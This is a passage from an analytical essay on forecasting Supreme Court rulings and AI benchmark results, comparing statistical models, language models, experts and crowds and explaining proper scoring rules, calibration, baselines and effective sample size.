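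They then built a system to recover some of the loss. It looks up similar earlier cases, gives recent ones more weight, and adjusts each prediction for the date. On the later cases it scored 0.715, compared with 0.675 for BERT in the same trials and 0.694 for a method that Chalkidis and Søgaard had designed for this kind of shift. That closes about a third of the gap to the random-split score. Some of the gain may come from fresher information, because the system could look up results from earlier in the test period, as a live forecaster could.

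Random splits also inflate models' scores on legal tasks other than predicting rulings. *EUROPA* (2024) tested a model that produces key phrases for legal documents in 24 languages. Its F-score was higher with a random split than with a split by date, by 14.1 percentage points for phrases that appear in the document and 11.1 points for phrases that do not.

Dividing the old data in other ways may not reveal how much worse a model will do on new data. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) reports an experiment with a program that estimates translation quality. Its typical error was 0.630 on the standard test cases, and 0.652 and 0.626 on two other splits of the data, one of which was chosen to be difficult. On a new sample, the error was 0.813.

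The cause can be mundane. In another experiment in the same paper, a headline-writing model trained on text from 1999 to 2003 did better than one trained on text from 1994 to 1998, partly because the spelling "US" had become more common relative to "U.S."

The size of the loss presumably depends on how much a court's circumstances change. *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) compares Ukrainian court decisions from three periods separated by the country's geopolitical upheavals. It warns that courts without such upheavals may show a different pattern.

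For the U.S. Supreme Court, the shuffled and walk-forward test scores come from different models and years. Stiglitz cites a model by Kaufman and colleagues that used the content of oral arguments and got 74 percent of cases from 2005 to 2015 right. Kaufman and colleagues shuffled their cases, which risks leakage within a term. Their score therefore doesn't establish an improvement on the 70.2 percent that Katz and colleagues got from a walk-forward test.

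### The contest of 2002

The 2002 contest between legal experts and the model of Martin and colleagues avoided most of these errors, because it was a live test. The model was very simple. It used six facts about each case:

- the appeals court it came from
- its subject
- the type of petitioner, such as an employer or an injured person
- the type of respondent, the party on the other side
- whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative
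- whether the petitioner argued that a law or practice was unconstitutional

Martin and colleagues coded the subject and the political direction from the petitioner's brief, so these codes could not depend on who later won, whereas the corresponding codes in the Supreme Court Database can.

The researchers built decision trees for each Justice from the 628 earlier cases. According to Washington University's web page for the project, some Justices' forecasts also depended on the forecasts for others. The trees predicted liberal or conservative votes, which the researchers then converted into votes to affirm or reverse. For instance, if the lower court had ruled conservatively, a liberal vote became a vote to reverse.

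The six facts were too crude to distinguish between two affirmative action cases. In *Grutter v. Bollinger*, the lower court had upheld a law school's use of race in admissions, and *Gratz v. Bollinger* concerned undergraduate admissions at the same university. The model therefore forecast that Justice Sandra Day O'Connor would vote to reverse in both cases, but she did so only in *Gratz*.

The experts were 71 academics and 12 appellate lawyers, and 38 of the 83 had clerked for a Justice. The researchers asked each expert to forecast only cases in their own field, and aimed for three experts per case. They supplied the lower court's opinion and references to the briefs, but the experts could use anything else they liked. Experts on the same case did not discuss it.

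The model predicted 51 of 68 cases correctly (75.0 percent). The experts made 171 forecasts for the same cases and got 101 right (59.1 percent). The two were about equally accurate on individual votes, where the model got 400 of 600 right (66.7 percent) and the experts got 1,015 of 1,494 right (67.9 percent).

The experts score higher if the majority's prediction is counted in each case. They had a majority in 61 cases and were right in 40 of them, which is the 66 percent that Stiglitz reports for the panel. In the other seven cases, only two experts answered and they disagreed. Martin and colleagues estimated that a third expert in those cases would have made the panel right in 64.7 percent of all 68 cases.

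| How the experts' forecasts count | Experts' score | Chance of so large a difference if the two were equally good |
|---|---|---|
| Every forecast separately | 59.1% | 2.5% |
| By majority, with ties counted as wrong | 58.8% | 6.7% |
| By majority, with ties estimated | 64.7% | 26.2% |

The evidence that the model was better is therefore strong or weak depending on how one counts the experts. The percentages in the right-hand column are also approximate, because the statistical test treats the two sets of forecasts as independent, even though they cover the same cases.

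The experts could match the model at predicting votes but do worse at predicting case outcomes because some votes matter more than others. Justice O'Connor often held the deciding vote, so a forecaster who got the other eight votes right in a 5–4 case but missed hers would usually get the case wrong. The experts predicted her votes less accurately than any other Justice's. The model did considerably better than the experts on her and on Justices Kennedy and Rehnquist.

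The experts did better in technical cases about the powers of courts. *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete* concerned whether a defendant could move a lawsuit from state to federal court. All three experts correctly forecast that the Court would affirm unanimously, while the model forecast a 5–4 reversal. The ruling probably depended on the wording of a statute, which the six facts did not include.

The contest did not compare the model with a rule that always predicts reversal. If the Court had reversed at 63 percent, the rate over the 35 terms that Katz and colleagues used for comparison, that rule would have got about 43 of the 68 cases right, eight fewer than the model. At 73 percent, the rate in Stiglitz's sample for October Term 2024, it would have got about 50 right, one fewer than the model. The model's 75 percent accuracy is good evidence that simple statistics could compete with lawyers, but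 much weaker evidence that the model could beat always predicting reversal.

Later models have met the same objection. ABA Journal's *Computer model uses SCOTUS arguments to predict outcomes* describes CourtCast, which predicted outcomes from the number of words the Justices addressed to each lawyer, the sentiment of those words and the number of interruptions. Petitioners had won 68 percent of argued cases under Chief Justice Roberts, and the Supreme Court reporter Adam Liptak said that this and one other well-known fact, about how many questions each side gets, "will get you to 70 percent with your eyes closed".

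### A language model trained on one Court

Stiglitz used much richer information. He further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that Meta released in July 2024, on the Justices' votes from October Term 2010 to October Term 2023, then tested it on October Term 2024. He began with 2010 because Justice Elena Kagan joined the Court that year, and he thought older cases might dilute the information from recent ones. The dataset, including the test term, has only about 1,000 decisions and 9,000 votes.

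For each case, other language models turned the lower court's decision, the briefs and the oral argument transcript into a structured summary. The summary covered the legal stakes and how the Justices had questioned and interrupted each side. Stiglitz excluded press commentary and the time the Court took to decide, so the forecast was final when the argument ended.

His model gives the probability that each Justice will vote to reverse. To predict the outcome of a case from these probabilities, he simulated 10,000 sets of votes, in which the Justices tended to vote the same way, and counted how many ended in a reversal.

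Llama 3.1 came out before the test term began, so it could not have memorised that term's rulings. The models that prepared the summaries could have leaked outcomes, however. If one of them had a knowledge cutoff after a ruling, the result could have influenced how it described the stakes of the case.

The model got 74 percent of votes and 82 percent of cases right. Stiglitz also retrained two of the older models and ran them on the same term.

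| Forecaster, October Term 2024 | Votes right | Cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's language model | 74% | 82% |
| Random forest of Katz and colleagues | 68% | 75% |
| Same, using only features available at argument | 68% | 73% |
| Model from the 2002 contest, adapted | 68% | 72% |
| Always reverse | 65% | 73% |

The random forest was trained on about 80,000 votes cast since 1946. When limited to what a forecaster could have known at argument, it got 73 percent of cases right, the same as always predicting reversal. Features unavailable at argument, such as the time the Court took to decide, had added only about one correctly predicted case. The forest was still slightly more accurate than the reversal rule on individual votes. It had beaten its strongest baseline by 2.7 percentage points over two centuries, so a tie in a single term is not very surprising, but gives a litigant no reason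 to use the model instead of always guessing reversal.

The 2002 model's performance has dropped more. Its original design uses only cases decided by the same nine Justices, and the current nine had sat together for just two terms before the test. Trained on those two terms, it got 70 percent of cases right. Stiglitz then trained it on all terms since 2010, which meant dropping the links between Justices, and it got 72 percent right. The method beat the experts in 2002 but was slightly worse than a constant guess in 2024. In 2002 it had eight terms of data from a Court with the same nine members, and no recent Court has gone that long without a change.

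### Forty-six cases against forty-one

A lead of nine points over "always reverse" sounds large, but the test term had only 56 cases. The Court reversed in 41 of them and affirmed in 15. From Stiglitz's accuracy figures for each outcome, one can reconstruct what his model did:

| | Court reversed | Court affirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted "reverse" | 39 | 8 |
| Model predicted "affirm" | 2 | 7 |

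The model was right in 46 cases (39 reversals and 7 affirmances), and "always reverse" was right in 41. Both made the same prediction in the 47 cases where the model predicted "reverse", so the comparison depends entirely on the nine cases where the model predicted "affirm". The model got seven of those right and the baseline got two.

If the two were equally good, each of the nine would be like a coin toss. Nine tosses can fall in 512 ways, and 46 of those, or 9 percent, have at least seven heads (36 have seven, 9 have eight and 1 has nine). The baseline could have won by the same margin, so the usual test counts both directions, which doubles the probability (the p-value) to about 0.18. Researchers conventionally want a p-value below 0.05 before they rule out luck. A second term with the same seven-to-two split would lower the combined p-value to about 0.03.

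The votes are better evidence for the model. It predicted about 43 more of the 501 votes correctly than "always reverse" did. A lead that large would be very unlikely by chance if the votes were independent. Justices' votes in the same case tend to go together, so the evidence is weaker than that, but the model evidently learned something about individual Justices.

The model also often got affirmances wrong, missing eight of the 15. Stiglitz thinks it falls back on "reverse" when the signals in a case are weak, which is sensible given how often the Court reverses. He reports that it missed five of the six unanimous affirmances, including the TikTok case, but his breakdown by vote margin implies only three errors among all the unanimous rulings.

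With so few cases, tuning can also inflate a model's accuracy. Stiglitz says that repairing a fault in the training data raised accuracy by two to four percentage points. On 56 cases, two points is about one case. He used separate validation data to set how strongly the model assumes Justices vote together, which is the right practice. If any choice was made by looking at the 2024 results, the 82 percent would partly reflect luck.

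Stiglitz warns that the results come from a single term and that a new Justice, or a shift in the politics of an issue, could make what the model learned less reliable. By this test, the results also count as a backtest, because he published them ten months after the term ended.

### The FantasySCOTUS crowd

The strongest competitor in most recent terms has been a crowd of amateurs. Josh Blackman, one of the researchers behind the random forest, launched FantasySCOTUS in 2009 as a league in which anyone could predict the Court's cases. Reason (2011) reported that 5,000 members made over 11,000 predictions on the 81 cases of October Term 2009. Members averaged about two predictions each, so most must have covered only a few cases. The top-ranked players got more than 75 percent right.

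Some players put in a lot of work. After the 2024 term, The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) interviewed a competitor who lives outside the United States and had listened to every oral argument since 2022. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026), Blackman recalls that the best players predicted up to 85 percent of cases correctly.

The best player's score is a poor guide to how well that player will do next term. Suppose 1,000 players each have a 70 percent chance of getting any case right, independently of one another. In a term of 60 cases, about six of them will get at least 51 (85 percent) right. Picking the best player inflates the score in the same way as tuning on the test set, except that it selects people instead of versions of a model. The crowd's combined forecast avoids this problem, as long as the organisers fix the method of combining predictions beforehand.

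An early comparison with an expert shows how much a forecaster's score can depend on whether skipped cases count as wrong. Josh Blackman's blog post *FantasySCOTUS v. SCOTUSBlog* (2011) compared the crowd with Tom Goldstein of SCOTUSblog, a website that covers the Court, on the last 14 cases of a term. It reported 11 correct forecasts for the crowd (79 percent) and 9 for Goldstein (64 percent). But Goldstein made no forecast in two of the cases, and he was right in 9 of the 12 he did forecast, or 75 percent.

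For October Term 2024, Stiglitz reports that the crowd predicted 81 percent of votes correctly and his model 74 percent. On cases, the model got 82 percent right and the crowd 76 percent, a difference of about three rulings. His breakdown by vote margin, which covers 54 cases, works out to 44 right for the model and 42 for the crowd. These results don't show that machines now predict the Court better than people do.

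The crowd had more information than the model. Its members could read commentary and change their predictions until just before the ruling, while the model's predictions were fixed at the end of argument. Even so, the crowd beat "always reverse" by only about three points on cases, compared with 16 points on votes. "Always reverse" can't identify dissenters, so it is easy to beat on votes when the Court is divided.

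### Language models and October Term 2025

General-purpose language models can also make these forecasts without special training on the Court. Stiglitz cites a test by Haim and colleagues in which several such models correctly predicted between 76 and 82 percent of cases in October Term 2023, slightly below the crowd's accuracy. The Court finished those rulings in mid-2024, so the training data of any model with a later knowledge cutoff may include the outcomes.

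October Term 2025 offers a cleaner test. The Court heard 59 cases (Bomboy, 2026, *The Supreme Court in Review*) and finished issuing opinions on June 30, 2026. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on all the argued cases. All four models were released before the term's first arguments, so their original training could not have included the rulings. But the paper is dated July 10, after the term ended. Unless the forecasts were fixed before each ruling, this was a backtest, and a model with web search could have looked up the answers.

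Stillwell and Harrington found that the models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but the usual accuracy figures overstated their ability. Much of their success on individual votes came from the Justices' ordinary ideological line-up, not from analysis of the case. The models also predicted ideological splits too often, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow technical grounds.

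Suppose a forecaster predicts that the six conservative Justices will outvote the three liberals in each of ten cases. Five cases split that way, three are unanimous conservative rulings, and two are unanimous liberal ones. The forecaster gets all nine votes right in each split case, six in each unanimous conservative ruling, and three in each unanimous liberal one. That is 69 of 90 votes, or 77 percent, and the right outcome in eight of the ten cases, without reading any briefs. A fair baseline for votes would therefore predict the usual line-up, which is much harder to beat than "always reverse".

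The four models are also old by now. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. Most of these are specialised systems, and general-purpose models are about six months behind them. Poor results from models released in 2025 would therefore be weak evidence of how well current systems could predict the Court's pending cases.

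Two projects made public forecasts during the term. Stiglitz has posted predictions from a version of his model on a research log since September 2025. The Economist built SCOTUSbot, which asks language models about the Court's cases. Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge* invited people to compete with it on several prominent cases. No overall score for either project seems to be public yet.

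The challenge had the features of a proper live test. For example, Good Judgment Open's *In Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections* (2025) asked whether the Court would let a group of voters and candidates challenge the counting of late-arriving ballots. The question opened on October 2, 2025, before the term began, and closed on January 14, 2026. Under rules set in advance, it would close as "No" if the Court did not decide the case that term. But the challenge covered cases editors had picked for their importance, so even a complete score would not show how well SCOTUSbot predicts the rest of the docket.

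The Economist's *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump* reported SCOTUSbot's prediction that President Trump would lose 8–1 over his attempt to limit birthright citizenship. The Court did rule against him. A contributor to Harvard Law School's *Evaluating Supreme Court's 2025-26 term* was dismayed by the vote but not the outcome, which suggests that the margin was narrower than SCOTUSbot predicted. In the same article, The Economist ridiculed his lawyers' claim that temporary visitors are not subject to American jurisdiction, so predicting the winner was probably an easy test.

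Commercial legal tools have also made forecasts before a ruling. After the oral argument in *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about police use of phone location data, National Law Review published predictions from CoCounsel, Harvey and Protégé. All three predicted that the Court would reverse, two by 5–4 and one by 7–2. The tools had the same case materials, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasters. A rule that always predicts reversal would also have made the same prediction.

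## Scoring forecasts stated as probabilities or ranges

Most of the comparisons so far have counted correct predictions, so a constant guess such as "always reverse" can score well when that outcome is common. Counting also leaves out how sure the forecaster was. If one forecaster gives a 51 percent chance of reversal and another gives 99 percent, both get credit for a correct prediction when the Court reverses, though a client deciding whether to settle would treat the two forecasts differently.

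F-scores fix part of this problem. Stiglitz reports an F-score of 0.72 for his model on individual votes, averaged over the two outcomes, and 0.40 for the "always reverse" rule, which misses every vote to affirm. But calculating an F-score still requires converting each probability to a plain "reverse" or "affirm".

### Two scores for a probability

The Brier score measures the accuracy of the probability itself. Let p be the stated probability of a reversal, and let y be 1 if the Court reverses and 0 if it doesn't.

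Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecast of an 80 percent chance of reversal scores 0.04 if the Court reverses and 0.64 if it affirms. Answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25.

The log score uses the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened.

Log score = average of −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

Lower is better here too. The 80 percent forecast scores 0.22 if the Court reverses and 1.61 if it affirms. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains this score in terms of the probability a forecaster assigned to the whole record of outcomes. If the cases are independent, that probability is the product of the probabilities the forecaster gave to the actual outcomes. Ranking forecasters by log score on the same cases gives the same order as ranking them by that product.

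Both are strictly proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating exactly what they believe, and only by doing so. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p. Her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when p equals q. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, points out that an error of e in the probability raises the average Brier score by e², whatever the true probability is. An error of 10 percentage points therefore raises it by only 0.01.

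The expected log score is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so the expected score is lowest at p = q.

Some other plausible scores do not uniquely reward honest forecasts. Suppose a contest used the average absolute gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), where lower is better. A forecaster who believes an event is 70 percent likely would expect a score of 0.42 for forecasting 70 percent and 0.30 for forecasting 100 percent, so the contest would reward exaggeration. Percent correct is less harmful because honesty never lowers the expected score, but any other forecast on the same side of 50 percent has the same expected score. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) therefore classes it as proper but not strictly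 proper.

The Brier and log scores can disagree about which of two forecasters is better. In an example Hoessly discusses, an event has a 10 percent chance, one forecaster says 0 percent and the other says 25 percent. The first forecaster has the better expected Brier score, 0.10 against 0.1125, but has a one-in-ten chance of an infinite penalty under the log score. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) point out a drawback of this severity in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, which is that a few bad misses can dominate a long record.

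Wrongly recorded outcomes weaken the guarantee for both scores. If a contest's organisers record 5 percent of answers incorrectly, a forecaster who is certain of an event does best by saying 95 percent. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites error rates of 1 to 5 percent for questions whose answers came from an automated web search.

### Calibration

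Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. A common way to measure calibration is to sort the forecasts into bins, such as 60 to 70 percent, and compare the average forecast in each bin with how often the events happened.

Expected calibration error = sum over bins of (share of all forecasts in the bin) × |average forecast − share of events that happened|

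Stiglitz used ten bins for votes and got 0.058, so the stated probabilities were off by about six percentage points on average. With only 56 cases, he used three bins and got 0.09. The number of bins affects the result, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1 percent chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated, because one in 100 is elected. A second forecaster gives five favourites 10 percent each and everyone else about 0.5 percent, and one of the favourites wins. Her calibration is worse, since one in five of her 10 percent forecasts came true, but she has told us much more about who would win.

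A low Brier score doesn't guarantee good calibration. Hoessly simulated one set of forecasts that were all 10 points too high, and another that were 10 points too high or too low at random. Both sets had a typical Brier score of 0.176, although only the first was consistently biased. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration.

### Skill, and the choice of baseline

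Skill measures how much better a forecaster scores than a baseline on the same cases.

Skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

Perfect foresight has a skill of 100 percent, matching the baseline gives zero, and doing worse gives a negative number.

Stiglitz compares his model's vote-level score of 0.17 with 0.35 for a baseline that predicts "reverse" with complete certainty, and describes the baseline's score as "essentially double" his model's. That baseline is weak, because nobody who knows the Court would give every vote a 100 percent chance of going one way. A fairer baseline forecasts every vote at the overall reversal rate. In the test term, the Justices cast 328 votes to reverse and 173 to affirm, a reversal rate of 65 percent. A constant forecast at the observed rate scores the rate times one minus the rate, here 0.65 × 0.35, or about 0.23.

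| October Term 2024 | Votes | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score of Stiglitz's model | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Brier score of "reverse" with certainty | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Brier score of a constant forecast (65% for votes, 73% for cases) | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Model's skill against "reverse" with certainty | 51% | 40% |
| Model's skill against the constant forecast | 25% | 18% |

The fairer baseline cuts the model's skill on votes by half. Against the same baseline, the model had less skill on cases than on votes, because case outcomes were more lopsided and therefore easier for a constant forecast to predict. Stiglitz takes the model's slightly lower Brier score on cases as a sign that its probabilities fit the outcomes somewhat better there, but that score does not adjust for how lopsided the outcomes were.

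The 65 percent figure comes from the test term, so nobody could have known it in October 2024. But a forecaster who had guessed 60 or 70 percent from earlier terms would also have scored about 0.23, because small errors in a probability barely change the score.

Skill is useful for reporting results but risky for awarding prizes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. Suppose a contest pays for skill on a single vote, measured against a constant forecast of a 65 percent chance of reversal. The baseline scores 0.12 if the vote is to reverse and 0.42 if it is to affirm. Skill divides the forecaster's score by the baseline's, so errors count for more when the vote is to reverse. A forecaster who also believes the chance is 65 percent maximises expected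 skill by forecasting 86 percent. This incentive to exaggerate fades when organisers compute skill over many independent forecasts, and it disappears if they subtract the baseline's score instead of dividing by it.

Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare, because some questions are easier than others. Even within one set, the score gives more weight to close calls. Paleka and colleagues consider 50 questions with a 50 percent chance and 50 with a 5 percent chance. A forecaster who predicts every 5 percent question perfectly but answers 50 percent on all the close calls averages about 0.125. One who answers 5 percent on all the rare events but lowers her score on the close calls from 0.25 to 0.15 does better, averaging about 0.10.

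### Forecasting a number

A benchmark result is a number, so a forecaster can give a range of likely scores, for example by stating percentiles. Suppose she gives 45 percent as the 10th percentile of a new model's score, 60 as the 50th and 80 as the 90th. This means she thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of a score below 45, an even chance of one below 60, and a nine-in-ten chance of one below 80.

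Quantile loss, also called pinball loss, marks each percentile separately. Write the percentile as a fraction t, so the 10th is 0.1.

- If the outcome is above the stated value, the loss is t × the distance between them.
- If the outcome is below it, the loss is (1 − t) × the distance.

This scoring rewards honesty. If she raises a stated percentile by one point, her penalty falls by t when the outcome is above it and rises by 1 − t when the outcome is below. The expected decrease and increase are equal when the chance of an outcome below the stated value is t, which is the definition of that percentile.

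If the new model scores 73 percent, her losses compare as follows with those of someone who forecast no change from the previous model's 50 percent.

| Percentile | Her value | Her loss | Loss for "no change" at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 45 | 0.1 × 28 = 2.8 | 0.1 × 23 = 2.3 |
| 50th | 60 | 0.5 × 13 = 6.5 | 0.5 × 23 = 11.5 |
| 90th | 80 | 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 | 0.9 × 23 = 20.7 |
| Total | | 10.0 | 34.5 |

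The "no change" baseline does badly partly because it allows for no uncertainty, like a forecast of "reverse" with 100 percent confidence in every case. A fairer baseline would put a range around 50, based on how much scores had moved between earlier models. With percentiles of 40, 50 and 65, its total loss would be 22.0, and her skill measured against it would be 55 percent instead of 71 percent.

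The loss also penalizes ranges that are too wide or too narrow. If she had kept her middle value of 60 but given a range of 20 to 99, her total loss would have been 14.4. With a range of 58 to 62, it would have been 17.9.

Checking only how often ranges contain the outcome doesn't show whether they are wider when the outcome is harder to predict. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 forecasts of a series that was much harder to predict at some times than at others. They compared three methods of producing ranges meant to contain the next value 95 percent of the time, and all three did so almost exactly. The best method widened its range when the next value was more uncertain, and its average penalty under a proper scoring rule for ranges was 9.55. The method that used the same range every time had an average penalty of 16.09. The third method had the narrowest ranges on average, but its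 average penalty was 10.64 because it shrank its range to a single point when uncertainty was greatest.

If the forecaster gives a full probability distribution instead of a few percentiles, the usual score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Let F(x) be the stated probability that the result is x or lower.

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

Here y is the actual result, and 1{x ≥ y} equals 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up the Brier scores for the question "Will the result be x or lower?" over every possible x. In the example, she gave a 50 percent chance at x = 60 and the answer was no, which contributes 0.25. She gave 90 percent at x = 80 and the answer was yes, which contributes 0.01.

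The CRPS is in the same units as the result. For a single-number forecast it equals the absolute error, so the "no change" forecast of 50 scores 23 points. Doubling the average quantile loss approximates the CRPS, giving 6.7 for her forecast and exactly 23 for "no change". The approximation is rough because it uses only three percentiles, and more would improve it. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* notes that several large forecasting competitions, on topics including energy demand, have used scores of this kind.

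### Thresholds and the ends of the scale

Organisers often ask a yes-or-no question instead, such as "Will the model score at least 70 percent?" Suppose our forecaster gives this a 30 percent chance. If the model scores 73, her Brier score is 0.49. If it scores 69, her Brier score is 0.09, even though the two results are nearly the same. A result of 95 would also give her a Brier score of 0.49.

Forecasters with very different expectations can also get the same score on the threshold question. Suppose another forecaster gives the same 30 percent chance of reaching 70 but has percentiles of 15, 30 and 80, because he expects the model to do poorly. Both get 0.49 on the threshold question, but on quantile loss he scores 28.0 and she scores 10.0. Asking about several thresholds recovers most of the lost information, and asking about all of them amounts to using the CRPS. A single threshold makes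 sense when something depends on it, such as whether a rule applies to models scoring above 70.

Percentage points can be misleading near 0 or 100. A rise from 50 to 54 percent removes 8 percent of a model's errors, while a rise from 95 to 99 percent removes 80 percent. Log-odds, defined as ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) for a score s written as a fraction, reflect this difference. The first rise is 0.16 in log-odds and the second is 1.65.

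Bosse and colleagues made a similar argument about epidemics, recommending that forecasts be scored on the logarithm of case counts as well as on the counts themselves. Applying the same strictly increasing function to both the forecast and the outcome keeps the score proper, so forecasters still have no reason to misstate their beliefs. But it can change the rankings, as the log scale did for models that forecast COVID-19 in Europe. Organisers therefore need to choose the scale before they see the results.

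A score of exactly 0 or 100 percent has infinite log-odds, so the organisers need a rule for such scores, such as treating 200 right out of 200 as 200.5 out of 201. Log-odds also magnify chance differences between scores near 100 percent. On a benchmark of 200 problems, scores of 98 and 99 percent differ by only two problems, and a couple of errors in the answer key could account for that.

### How many tests are there?

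Even a good scoring method needs many outcomes to separate good forecasters from mediocre ones. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, give the example of telling a sound 70 percent forecast from a poor 60 percent one. The sound forecast's Brier score is better by only 0.01 on average, while luck moves the difference on any one question by about 0.09. It takes about 340 independent questions for the expected lead to reach twice its standard error, which measures how far luck typically moves an average. At 60 cases a term, the Supreme Court would take almost six years to decide that many.

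Related outcomes provide less evidence than their number suggests. If each pair of results in a group of n has correlation r, the effective sample size is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

The effective number of results is the number of independent results whose average would be equally affected by luck. Suppose a company releases a new model and testers run it on ten benchmarks. If the model is unexpectedly good, most of its scores will beat the forecasts. With a correlation of 0.5 between the forecast errors, the ten results count as 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8. More benchmarks would hardly help, because at that correlation the effective number can't exceed 2. Matching 340 independent questions would take about 185 releases, each tested on ten benchmarks, even if the releases were independent of one another.

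The nine votes in a court case are also not independent. *Justice Blocks and Predictability of U.S. Supreme Court Votes* compared real Courts from 1953 to 2004 with "ideal" ones whose Justices voted independently, and found that each Justice's vote was easier to predict from the others' in the real Courts. The Washington Post's *Supreme Court Independence, by the Numbers* describes another measure, by the researcher Sirovich, which runs from 1 for Justices who always vote together to 9 for Justices who ignore alliances. The Court of 1994 to 2002 scored 4.68, or 6.2 without the unanimous rulings, which made up 47 percent of the total.

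These studies measure how closely votes are related, but a test of forecasts depends on how closely the forecaster's errors are related. If errors within a case had a correlation of 0.3, the 501 votes of October Term 2024 would count as roughly 150 independent votes. Scoring each case once avoids estimating the correlation but discards information about individual Justices.

Dependence also affects the forecast itself. If each of nine Justices has a 60 percent chance of voting to reverse and they vote independently, the Court reverses 73 percent of the time. If they always vote together, it reverses 60 percent of the time. A model can therefore give well-calibrated probabilities for votes but poorly calibrated ones for cases.

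### When the better score goes to the worse forecaster

A proper score rewards honesty on average, but a contest that rewards only the winner can favour gamblers. Suppose ten questions all depend on whether a new model turns out to be strong, which has an even chance. An honest forecaster says 50 percent to each and scores 0.25. A gambler says 100 percent to each and scores either 0, which is perfect, or 1. His average of 0.5 is twice as bad, but he has an even chance of a perfect score. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who had structured his answers "to maximize my probability of winning". They suggest testing forecasters over several separate periods, with new forecast dates as well as new outcomes, so that one lucky guess can't decide every round.

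*Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Sethi, Seager and colleagues, 2025) raises a related objection, that averaging a model's Brier score over every day before an election can reward the model's flaws. Suppose a candidate's chance of winning is really 50 percent throughout. A sound model gives 50 percent every day. A flawed one jumps to 80 percent after the party convention, stays there for half the campaign and then predictably falls back to 50. If the candidate wins, the flawed model averages 0.145 and the sound one 0.25. If she loses, the flawed model averages 0.445 and the sound one still averages 0.25. The election happens only once, so the flawed model has a 50 percent chance of getting the better score.

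Their alternative is to test whether a trader who believed the model would make money on a prediction market. If the market price stayed at 50 cents, a trader using the flawed model would buy after the convention, sell when the forecast fell back, and earn nothing. In the 2024 U.S. elections, none of the three statistical models they tested beat the market on the presidency, though some clearly did in less prominent races.

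The trading test requires a market on the same events, a limit that Sethi, Seager and Cai (2024) acknowledged when they proposed an earlier version. Its profits also depend on how much risk the trader accepts. Gelman (2025), in a blog post also titled *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds*, replied that a single national election is still a sample of one, no matter how many days of forecasts it supplies. Gelman, who worked on one of the three models, added that a different design choice would probably have improved its result. Market prices and published forecasts also influence each other, so they aren't independent.

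Where no market exists, organisers can score one forecast per event, made at a fixed time before the outcome, across many events. If the flawed model on the scoring date gives one candidate an 80 percent chance in each of 20 independent elections whose true odds are even, it outscores the sound model only when at least 14 of those candidates win. This happens about 6 percent of the time.

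## When a benchmark score can settle a forecast

All of these scoring rules compare a forecast with a result. A court issues one official ruling, but different testers can get different scores from the same AI model. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, it reported that the model solved about 25 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research group that built the benchmark, got at most 18.7 percent when it ran o3 itself. A forecast of 22 percent would have been too low by OpenAI's figure and too high by Epoch AI's.

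### The parts of a score

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, separates the parts of a score with an equation:

Y = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Y | The published score |
| θ | The ability of model m on date t (possibly several abilities) |
| h | The function that turns ability into a score, which depends on the benchmark b and its version v |
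| p | The prompts, tools and procedure |
| r | The computing budget for answering |
| j | The judge (a person, a program or another AI model) and the scoring method |
| ε | Random error |

The test protocol covers p and r. Costa uses the equation to account for what goes into Y, and doesn't estimate any of the terms. Fitting a trend line to past scores means treating every change in Y as a change in θ, which is a mistake if another term changed too.

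Scores have changed in several of these ways while the model stayed the same. METR, a research organisation, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that GPT-4o's time horizon on the same tasks fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes when METR switched testing software. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) explains a statistical mistake that METR corrected in March. The correction cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent, although the models' answers had not changed. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, reported slightly higher scores in August because it had improved its grading.

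### Costa's audit

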